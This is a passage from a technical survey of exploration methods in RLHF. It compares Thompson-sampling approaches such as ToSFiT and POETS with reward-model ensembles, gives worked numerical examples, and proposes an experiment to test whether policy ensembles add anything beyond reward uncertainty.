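A few months earlier, Feng and Fu (2025) had used the same pairing in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm keeps a posterior over functions that give the long-run value of each action. In each round it draws one function, follows the policy that is best for it, and has a rater compare the result with that of the previous round's policy. Exploration comes from the random draw instead of a bonus, so the algorithm needs a whole distribution, whereas XPO needs only one policy.

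Feng and Fu prove that regret grows roughly as √T for a broad range of function classes. The bound depends on the Bellman eluder dimension, which measures how many times new observations can reveal errors that earlier ones did not. However, averaging over the posterior can produce functions outside the original class, so the analysis needs a larger class. Feng and Fu acknowledge that using the larger class can make regret proportional to T even when the original class is finite.

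The bound also contains the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Feng and Fu give this factor as 2 for the Bradley-Terry model. But at a reward difference of 10, the slope is about 0.000045, so the factor is about 22,000. The bound therefore still depends exponentially on the range of rewards.

The paper describes computing the posterior as the bottleneck of its algorithm and reports no experiments. Applying the algorithm to a language model would also require finding the best policy for each draw from the posterior, which could mean a new training run every round.

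### Training a policy to do Thompson sampling

ToSFiT, the method in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025), avoids this search for the best response. Thompson sampling picks each response with the probability that it is the best one given the data, which the paper calls the probability of maximality. If a language model gave every response this probability, sampling from the model would be Thompson sampling, without a search through all possible texts.

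The beliefs about rewards come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For any response x, it gives an expected reward μₓ and a standard deviation σₓ, which shrinks as the algorithm observes the rewards of similar responses. ToSFiT trains the policy to maximise

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[\,\mu_x + \sigma_x \sqrt{-2 \ln \pi(x)}\,\Big]$$

The bonus is large for responses that are both uncertain and rare. With σ = 1, it is 1.2 for a response with a probability of 0.5, 3.0 at 0.01 and 5.3 at one in a million. With σ = 0, there is no bonus, however rare the response. Unlike this bonus, an ordinary entropy reward encourages variety even when there is nothing left to learn.

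The policy that maximises V gives each response a probability close to, but not exactly, its probability of maximality. Suppose the polite email has an expected reward of 1 and the curt one 0, and the two rewards are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the polite email is better is 0.76, but V is highest when the policy writes it with probability 0.66. If both standard deviations fall to 0.1, the probability that the polite email is better is almost 1, and the policy writes it with probability 0.99.

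Under KL regularisation with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both emails equal probability, the fine-tuned policy would give the polite email a probability of 0.73 in both cases, because β sets the fine-tuned policy's spread. In ToSFiT, the spread depends on how much uncertainty remains given the data.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. The Gaussian process computes μ and σ from all the scores so far. Before the first round, a program scores sixteen responses from the initial model to set the scale.
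2. The policy writes sixteen responses.
3. The algorithm takes a gradient step on V, using the Gaussian process's predictions for all sixteen.
4. A program scores one of the sixteen, and the result goes into the Gaussian process.

So the policy learns from sixteen predicted rewards for each reward that the program computes.

In the gradient step, each response gets the weight

$$\mu_x + \sigma_x \left(s - \frac{1}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{-2 \ln \pi(x)}$$

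from which the algorithm subtracts the average weight of the other fifteen. In the example with standard deviations of 1, suppose the policy writes the polite email with a probability of only 0.2. The polite email then has a weight of 2.24 and the curt one −0.83, so training makes the polite one more likely. At 0.66 both weights are 0.80, and the policy stops changing. Menet and colleagues show that after dividing by the standard deviation, this is exactly the rule that GRPO uses, so ToSFiT amounts to GRPO with a different reward.

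### Regret from a policy that lags behind

With a real language model, one gradient step per round does not reach the maximum of V. The regret bound for ToSFiT has a separate term for this:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^{*} - R_{x_t}\big)\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{c\, H\, T\, \gamma_T} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_t(\tilde\pi_t) - V_t(\pi_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here R* is the reward of the best response, c depends on the noise in the scores, and H is the average entropy of the policy. As in the theorem for POETS, γ_T is the most information about the rewards that T observations could provide. In the last term, π̃_t is the policy that would maximise V in round t, and π_t is the policy that writes the responses.

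The first term is unavoidable because the rewards have to be learned. An earlier bound for the ideal policy grew with the square root of the number of possible responses. Proteins of 100 amino acids have about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so that bound was too large to be useful. The new bound depends on the entropy, which is at most about 300 for such proteins, and on γ_T, which grows only slowly if the reward is linear in a moderate number of features.

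The second term measures how far training lags behind the reward model. In the example, V is 1.76 for the ideal policy and 1.09 for the policy that writes the polite email 20% of the time. The difference adds 0.67 to the bound in every round the lag persists. If the policy never caught up, the bound would grow in proportion to T even with a perfect posterior over rewards. Representing uncertainty about rewards is therefore not enough, because the policy also has to act on it.

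Menet and colleagues conclude that training should start from a pretrained model with an informative prompt, so that its responses are already in roughly the right region, and then change the model cautiously. Their experiments support this. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made results much worse on the circuit task. On the password task, a high learning rate helped at first because the policy followed its target closely, but progress later stalled as the model lost what it had learned in pretraining. On proteins, taking several gradient steps per round improved results for the same number of evaluations, as one would expect if the policy's lag behind its target was lowering reward.

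The theorem holds for any policy, so it gives a sufficient condition but doesn't prove that ToSFiT meets it. The lag isn't guaranteed to shrink, partly because the gradient comes only from responses that the policy has sampled. A response with a probability of one in a million would get a large bonus, but it appears about once in 62,500 batches of sixteen. Until it appears, its probability can rise only if similar responses are sampled and training makes them more likely.

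### Three design tasks

ToSFiT's three tasks are the ones on which POETS later competed with it. All of them use computed rewards, not human choices.

| | Password answer | Proteins | Quantum circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Qwen3, 1.7 or 8 billion parameters | ProtGPT2, 0.74 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters |
| Reward | Similarity to a hidden answer | Predicted stability when heated | Low energy of a six-qubit state |
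| Input to the reward model | 256 numbers from a text embedding | 1,280 numbers from ProtGPT2's token embeddings | 210 physical quantities and whether the code is valid |

Menet and colleagues measured the best reward found so far, averaged over 25 random seeds, and ToSFiT did best on all three tasks. In the later comparison with POETS, however, a simple evolution strategy eventually overtook ToSFiT on circuits.

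Three of the baselines are especially informative because they used the same Gaussian process. One applied ordinary Thompson sampling to a fixed pool of 1,000 responses from the initial model. It found good solutions faster than unguided sampling, but could only choose responses from that pool. This is direct evidence that uncertainty about rewards is more useful when it can also change what the policy generates.

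Another baseline trained the policy on the expected reward μ alone. Its responses tended to become less varied, and it found worse solutions than ToSFiT. The third baseline added an ordinary entropy reward, using whichever of four strengths worked best on each task, and it also did worse than ToSFiT. So the gain came partly from giving the bonus to responses whose reward was uncertain, not just from training on predicted rewards or keeping the responses varied.

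The extra computation was small. On proteins, generating a batch of sixteen took 1.08 seconds, the gradient step took 0.21 seconds, and updating the Gaussian process took 0.0003 seconds.

Human feedback would be harder to model than the rewards in these tasks. In the password task, the reward is a similarity between embeddings, and the Gaussian process receives part of the same embedding as its input. In the circuit task, the reward is linear in the inputs. No known short list of features determines people's preferences so directly. The scores also had no noise, whereas raters are inconsistent and say only which of two responses they prefer. Menet and colleagues suggest replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble, which could supply μ and σ from human choices if each head's scores had the same average.

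### What the policy's spread records

Unlike ordinary sampling randomness, the randomness of a policy trained with ToSFiT represents uncertainty about which response is best. If training has caught up with the Gaussian process, a probability of 0.66 for the polite email is approximately the probability that this email is the best response. This uncertainty comes entirely from the Gaussian process.

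ToSFiT still has only one set of weights and no measure of uncertainty about them. If training lags and the policy gives the polite email a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.66, this looks just like a confident belief that the curt email is better. Only checking the policy against the reward model would reveal the discrepancy. Other sets of weights might fit the pretraining text equally well and give a neglected response far more probability, but ToSFiT has no access to them.

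XPO records even less about uncertainty. Its policy is a point estimate that the extra term deliberately biases towards optimism, and the policy's spread still depends on β. A response may be likely because raters have favoured it or because no rater has yet had a chance to reject it, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

Some researchers compute a score from one model and call it epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this for models that describe images. They blur the image, find the word the model would then predict, and check whether the model still favours that word over the correct one when the image is clear. The score identifies words that the model seems to predict without relying on the image. But it does not compare several plausible models,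 and their "exploration" changes the weight of individual tokens in a fixed set of comparisons rather than collecting new comparisons.

A single policy can explore consistently. The agent that tossed a coin at every step failed because its choices were independent, but a language model samples each token based on the previous ones. It can write a formal email half the time and an informal one the other half, without mixing the two styles in one email.

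A single policy cannot represent how beliefs about different prompts depend on each other. Suppose it is uncertain whether people generally prefer formal emails. In an ensemble, a member that writes formally to professors would also write formally to landlords, so feedback on one kind of email would change the predictions for both. A single policy gives each style a probability of 0.5 on both prompts, so the reward model has to represent that connection. The reward model also has to choose the questions for raters, because a single policy implies only one reward function and infomax needs disagreement between reward functions.

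## Whether language-model uncertainty adds anything to reward uncertainty

Every reward function implies a best policy, so an ensemble of reward models implies a range of policies. If that range captures all the relevant uncertainty about the policy, a separate ensemble of policies is redundant.

In principle, uncertainty about the language model adds nothing to uncertainty about the reward. Under KL regularisation, a reward function, a reference policy and β together determine one optimal policy, so with the reference policy and β fixed, any uncertainty about the best policy comes from uncertainty about the reward. Hahami and colleagues take this view, arguing that the uncertain quantity in RLHF is the reward because the rule for adding tokens to a text is known. Menet and colleagues use the correspondence between rewards and policies in reverse, which is why POETS can do without a reward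 model.

The argument assumes that the reference policy is known and fixed, that training finds the optimal policy, that the networks can express the right answer, and that some reward function fits people's choices. Each assumption fails to some extent in practice, but an ensemble of policies does not help with every failure.

### Is the reference policy known?

Engineers choose the reference policy and know its probabilities exactly, but it is also an estimate, from limited text, of how a competent person would write. Suppose nine of ten equally plausible reference policies give an excellent email a probability of one in a million, and the tenth gives it one in a thousand. If that email's reward is 1 higher than any other's and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes it 2.2% of the time under each of the nine and 96% of the time under the tenth. Beliefs about rewards cannot determine which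 reference policy is right, so in this case uncertainty about the language model adds something to reward uncertainty.

The reference policy may also change during training, as it does in the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues. If training reached the optimum that gives the email a probability of 2.2%, and the reference policy were then updated to match it, the next optimum would give the email a probability of 99.8%. If every step is exact, each reward function then determines a sequence of policies instead of a single one. Otherwise the sequence also depends on which responses the policy happened to sample during training.

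### A response that deserves 2% but almost never appears

The assumption of exact optimisation fails most clearly for rare responses. Zeng and colleagues note that computing the optimal policy exactly requires knowing all the available responses, and nobody can list every possible email. In practice, training improves the policy by sampling responses.

Suppose the current policy is the reference policy, which gives the excellent email a probability of one in a million. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the email's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and so produces it 2.2% of the time. Sixteen samples would include the email 29% of the time under the optimal policy, but only about 16 times in a million under the current one. If each of 200,000 training prompts had one such response, drawing 16 samples per prompt would produce it for about three prompts under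 the current policy and about 59,000 under the optimal policy.

Being unsure about the reward barely changes this. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the email is better by 1 and a 90% chance that it is no better than the rest. Hahami and colleagues show how to fold such uncertainty into a single effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This gives the email an effective advantage of 0.77, and the optimal policy for that advantage writes the email 0.22% of the time. Averaging the optimal policies for the two hypotheses also gives 0.22%. Beliefs about rewards therefore already imply that the email should appear in about 3.5% of batches of sixteen, but the current policy doesn't reflect those beliefs.

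So the failure comes from limited computation, not from missing knowledge about preferences. An ensemble of policies fixes it only if some member gives the email a probability much higher than one in a million. Taking more samples, or training the policy towards uncertain rewards as ToSFiT does, addresses the problem more directly.

The value of the missing response also matters. In this example, the optimal policy improves the KL-regularised objective by only 0.002, because it still rarely writes the email and is penalised for doing so. If the advantage were 2, the optimal policy would write the email 99.8% of the time and the objective would rise by 0.62, yet sixteen samples from the current policy would be just as unlikely to include it. The optimal policy writes the email about half the time when the advantage is β ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4. With β = 1, an advantage of 1 would justify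 a probability of only 2.7 in a million, so missing the email would barely affect the objective. The case for representing uncertainty about the policy is therefore strongest when β is small and a rare response is far better than the common ones.

### Knowing a good response without being able to write it

A policy can represent rewards accurately and still rarely write correct responses, so a set of policies that represents beliefs about rewards may not also write the responses that a single policy neglects. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy's implicit reward can put every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even though the policy gives correct responses at most e^(δ/β) times their probability under the reference policy. With δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting probability of one in a million,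 that limit is again 2.2%. The starting probability can be far lower for harder problems.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on pairs of a valid and an invalid route. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the language model generated no valid route for any of the networks, including those it had trained on.

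An ensemble of such policies could therefore hold excellent beliefs about rewards and still never show a rater a good response.

### When a network is too limited

Even with unlimited data, a network may be unable to express the right reward function or the right policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with RLHF that fits a reward model first, under each of these limitations. If the networks can express both the right reward function and the right policy, and training is exact, the two methods reach the same optimal policy, as expected from the redundancy argument.

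When the policy network is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF still finds the best policy that the network can express, but DPO may not. Collecting new choices online does not necessarily let DPO match RLHF. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and can do better. When both are too limited, either method can do better than the other.

These results concern point estimates, but they also indicate which ensemble to trust. With a limited policy network, each reward function still has a best attainable policy, so beliefs about rewards still determine which policy to aim for. Inferring rewards from the policy becomes unreliable, however, because a policy that cannot express the optimum has a distorted implicit reward. With a limited reward model, all members of a reward ensemble may agree on a wrong answer that a policy could have avoided, so an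 ensemble of policies would add something.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model, which only has to score the finished text. Suppose the excellent email again has an advantage of 1 with β = 0.1, but now depends on two unusual tokens in a row, each with probability 0.001 under the reference policy. The optimal policy raises the first token's probability to 2.3% and the second's, after the first, to 96%. To set the first probability correctly, the policy has to learn that the first token is worth 0.31, although raters never judge that token alone. This value depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce the second token after the first.

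The extra complexity can require more data. If only 10 of 1,000 features affect people's preferences, a reward model's squared error after n choices can shrink roughly as 69/n. In a two-token problem that Shi and colleagues construct, the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks only as 1,000/n. But the proof of this gap relies on a method that searches for the features that matter, which is impractical when there are many. Their bound for a practical method is too loose to establish an advantage in the range where the DPO result applies.

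Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 existing comparisons, and a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Epistemic uncertainty also matters most when data is scarce, so this is a reason to keep a reward ensemble even if one adds an ensemble of policies.

### Two ensembles with the same blind spots

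Adding a second ensemble helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the reward model starts as a copy of the policy's network with a new output layer. If that network's features don't encode whether an email follows the late-work rules in the course syllabus, the policy will not favour emails that do, and none of the 100 reward heads will score them higher. Two unrelated networks that each miss an important feature 10% of the time would both miss it 1% of the time, but two copies of one network could both miss it nearly 10% of the time, and disagreement within either ensemble would not reveal the mistake.

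Reward ensembles provide evidence of this problem. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, and that the disagreement was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. They attributed this partly to the members being similar, because they had fine-tuned them all from one language model. Reward ensembles that shared a network were more successful in the two Google DeepMind studies, but the researchers took steps to keep the heads different.

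Policies that differ only in their last layer, as in POETS, can also agree perfectly about the responses on which they have the least data. Razin and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each response is one token and training on comparisons changes only the last layer. They prove that training never changes the implicit reward gap between two tokens that appear in none of the comparisons. Policies with identical starting points would therefore all imply a gap of zero for such a pair, however differently the algorithm weighted their data. The exact result does not extend to long responses or to training that also changes the shared network, but it is a good reason to give the policies different starting points.

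Implicit rewards also depend heavily on wording. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. When they paraphrased the responses, separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had evidently lowered the implicit reward of other ways. This adds to the risk that infomax picks pairs of emails that differ only in wording.

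In larger experiments with six language models, however, implicit rewards did about as well as separate reward models, or better, when the test moved to new subjects such as mathematics or code. Since the two kinds of model make different errors, a disagreement between them might reveal a mistake that neither ensemble would detect alone. This is a better reason to use both than the hope that two ensembles on one network will be independent.

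### Preferences that no reward function fits

A reward function can represent preferences only if people can rank any two responses and the rankings are consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Zeng and colleagues state both requirements. A group's rankings can be inconsistent even if each member's rankings are consistent.

Suppose a third of raters rank three emails A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the three emails the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. With enough data, every member of a reward ensemble converges to these predictions, so the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty even though every prediction is wrong by a sixth.

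Training a set of policies with the DPO loss would produce the same error, because each policy's implicit reward is also a reward function. With equal rewards, the optimal policy is the reference policy. If that policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a rival that always writes C would win 62% of comparisons against it. A policy that writes each email a third of the time would lose no more than half its comparisons on average against any rival. Adding uncertainty to a model that scores each email would not be enough to find this policy. An algorithm would have to model choices between pairs without reducing them to scores.

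### What training without a reward model can tell us

Asghari and colleagues tried dropping the reward model and updating the policy directly from choices, which one might expect to work if a policy can store everything that a reward model knows. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training, but they report that it was "not competitive" with online training that used a reward model. They do not specify which direct methods they tried.

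Neither side of that comparison used an ensemble, so it does not test whether uncertainty about the policy helps. But it suggests that a reward model is useful for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. One is that the model adds training data. For every 64 choices by raters, their online algorithm trains the policy on 256 pairs of responses, and the reward model supplies the preference for the roughly 192 pairs that no rater saw. Another possible reason, from the theory of Shi and colleagues, is that rewards can be easier to learn than policies.

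The reward model's advantage may also be partly due to the simulated rater, which was itself a reward model and so matched a learned one unusually well. The advantage could be smaller with real people.

POETS performed well with no reward model, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it receives a numerical score for every response. Exact scores for sixteen responses reveal all 120 reward gaps between them, whereas a rater's choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information about one gap. With so much feedback, there is less need for a separate model that generalises from it. POETS and ToSFiT performed about equally well on quantum circuits, which suggests that where an algorithm stores its uncertainty may matter little when scores are plentiful, though the same may not hold for choices.

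### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have varied epistemic uncertainty about both the policy and the reward model on preference data. The 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the reward model but not the policy, while the POETS and 3PO experiments varied the policy but used computed rewards.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, come closest to testing the two kinds of uncertainty both separately and together. They test a method that combines the model's own labels with those of an oracle, a trusted source of correct judgements. Their baselines include four ways of selecting pairs of responses for the oracle: at random, by the entropy of the policy's predictions, by the model's certainty about which response is better, and by both criteria together. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that one of their models solved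 after each round. The model solved 23.53% at the start.

| Round | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.34 | 26.43 | 27.15 | 28.92 |
| 2 | 28.05 | 30.41 | 32.48 | 31.76 |
| 3 | 31.31 | 33.21 | 34.62 | 35.89 |
| 4 | 34.57 | 36.56 | 37.28 | 39.41 |

After four rounds, the gain over random selection was 1.99 points for entropy alone, 2.71 for certainty alone and 4.84 for the combination, slightly more than the sum of the other two gains. But in the second round, the combination did worse than certainty alone. On harder competition problems, random selection did better than all three after the first round.

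The near-additive gains are not evidence for two ensembles, because the entropy measures sampling randomness in one policy and preference certainty, in this line of work, comes from the gap between two estimated rewards. *RewardUQ* classifies such gaps as measuring uncertainty about the preference but not about the reward itself. Both criteria also selected only among responses that a single policy had already written. Oh and colleagues tested a similar combination on chat tasks and found no consistent advantage in win rates.

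*ActiveDPO* (2025) more plausibly measures epistemic uncertainty. It uses no separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates the gradient of the implicit reward gap with respect to the language model's parameters, and compares its direction with the gradients for pairs that people have already judged. A pair scores highly if those judgments do little to constrain the parameters in its gradient's direction. Uncertainty about the policy's parameters is then the same quantity as uncertainty about rewards, which broadly fits the redundancy argument. But the method uses this quantity to select pairs, so it doesn't test whether using several policies would produce better candidates.

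### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare all four combinations of a point-estimate or ensemble reward model with a point-estimate or ensemble policy, each trained on the same number of human choices. Beyond being trained, the policies would be used only to generate candidate responses, with a randomly drawn member generating each one. Candidates would be selected by infomax if the reward model is an ensemble and at random otherwise. Excluding the policies from selection keeps a policy ensemble from acting as a second reward ensemble.

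In the example with ten policies, one policy gives the excellent email a probability of 0.1 and the other nine give it 0.001. The table shows the chance that a rater sees the email, assuming the reward ensemble always selects it when it is among the sixteen candidates.

| | One policy, with probability 0.001 | Ten policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Pair chosen with a reward ensemble | 1.6% | 16.1% |

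The benefits multiply, so adding the policies raises the chance by 14.5 percentage points when a reward ensemble chooses the pairs but by only 2 points when the pairs are random. If the redundancy argument is right in practice, the two columns should instead be about equal whenever there is a reward ensemble. They would also be about equal if all ten policies gave the same responses low probability, so the experiment should also record how much the policies' probabilities differ.

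A comparison between a single policy and a set of policies should control for how varied their responses are. Several policies together usually produce more variety than one, and that could help even if their disagreement was unrelated to what the data leave open. A simple control would be to raise the single policy's temperature until its responses are equally varied. A stricter one would be to train a single policy to imitate the average of the set and update it whenever the set changes. If it did as well as the set, there would be no need to keep separate policies for writing responses.

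Matching the computation is easier. Sixteen branches added 7.7% to the time per round in POETS, so a single policy could write about seventeen candidates instead of sixteen in the same time. In the example, this would raise its chance of writing the excellent email only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

Paying for real raters is the main difficulty. Training the four versions on 20,000 choices each takes 80,000 choices. Measuring whether the two ensembles reinforce each other takes many additional judgements, because the calculation combines four noisy win rates. With 10,000 independent judgements per version, the standard error of that combined effect is about 1 percentage point, before allowing for differences between training runs.

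Those differences can be large. In one setting that Oh and colleagues tested, a two-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points across runs. With active selection, the average barely changed and the standard deviation was 0.4. They also found that a policy could win more than 90% of comparisons scored by a weak automatic judge while its benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The experiment would therefore need several runs of each version and a test of general ability in addition to the raters' verdicts.

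A smaller first step is to compare only the two versions with a reward ensemble, one with a single policy and one with several. This is enough to decide whether to add policies to the existing algorithm. It needs half as many choices for training, and 5,000 judgements per version are enough for a standard error of 1 point. Prompts for which good responses are known to be rare should make up a large share of the test, since neither side expects much difference on the others.
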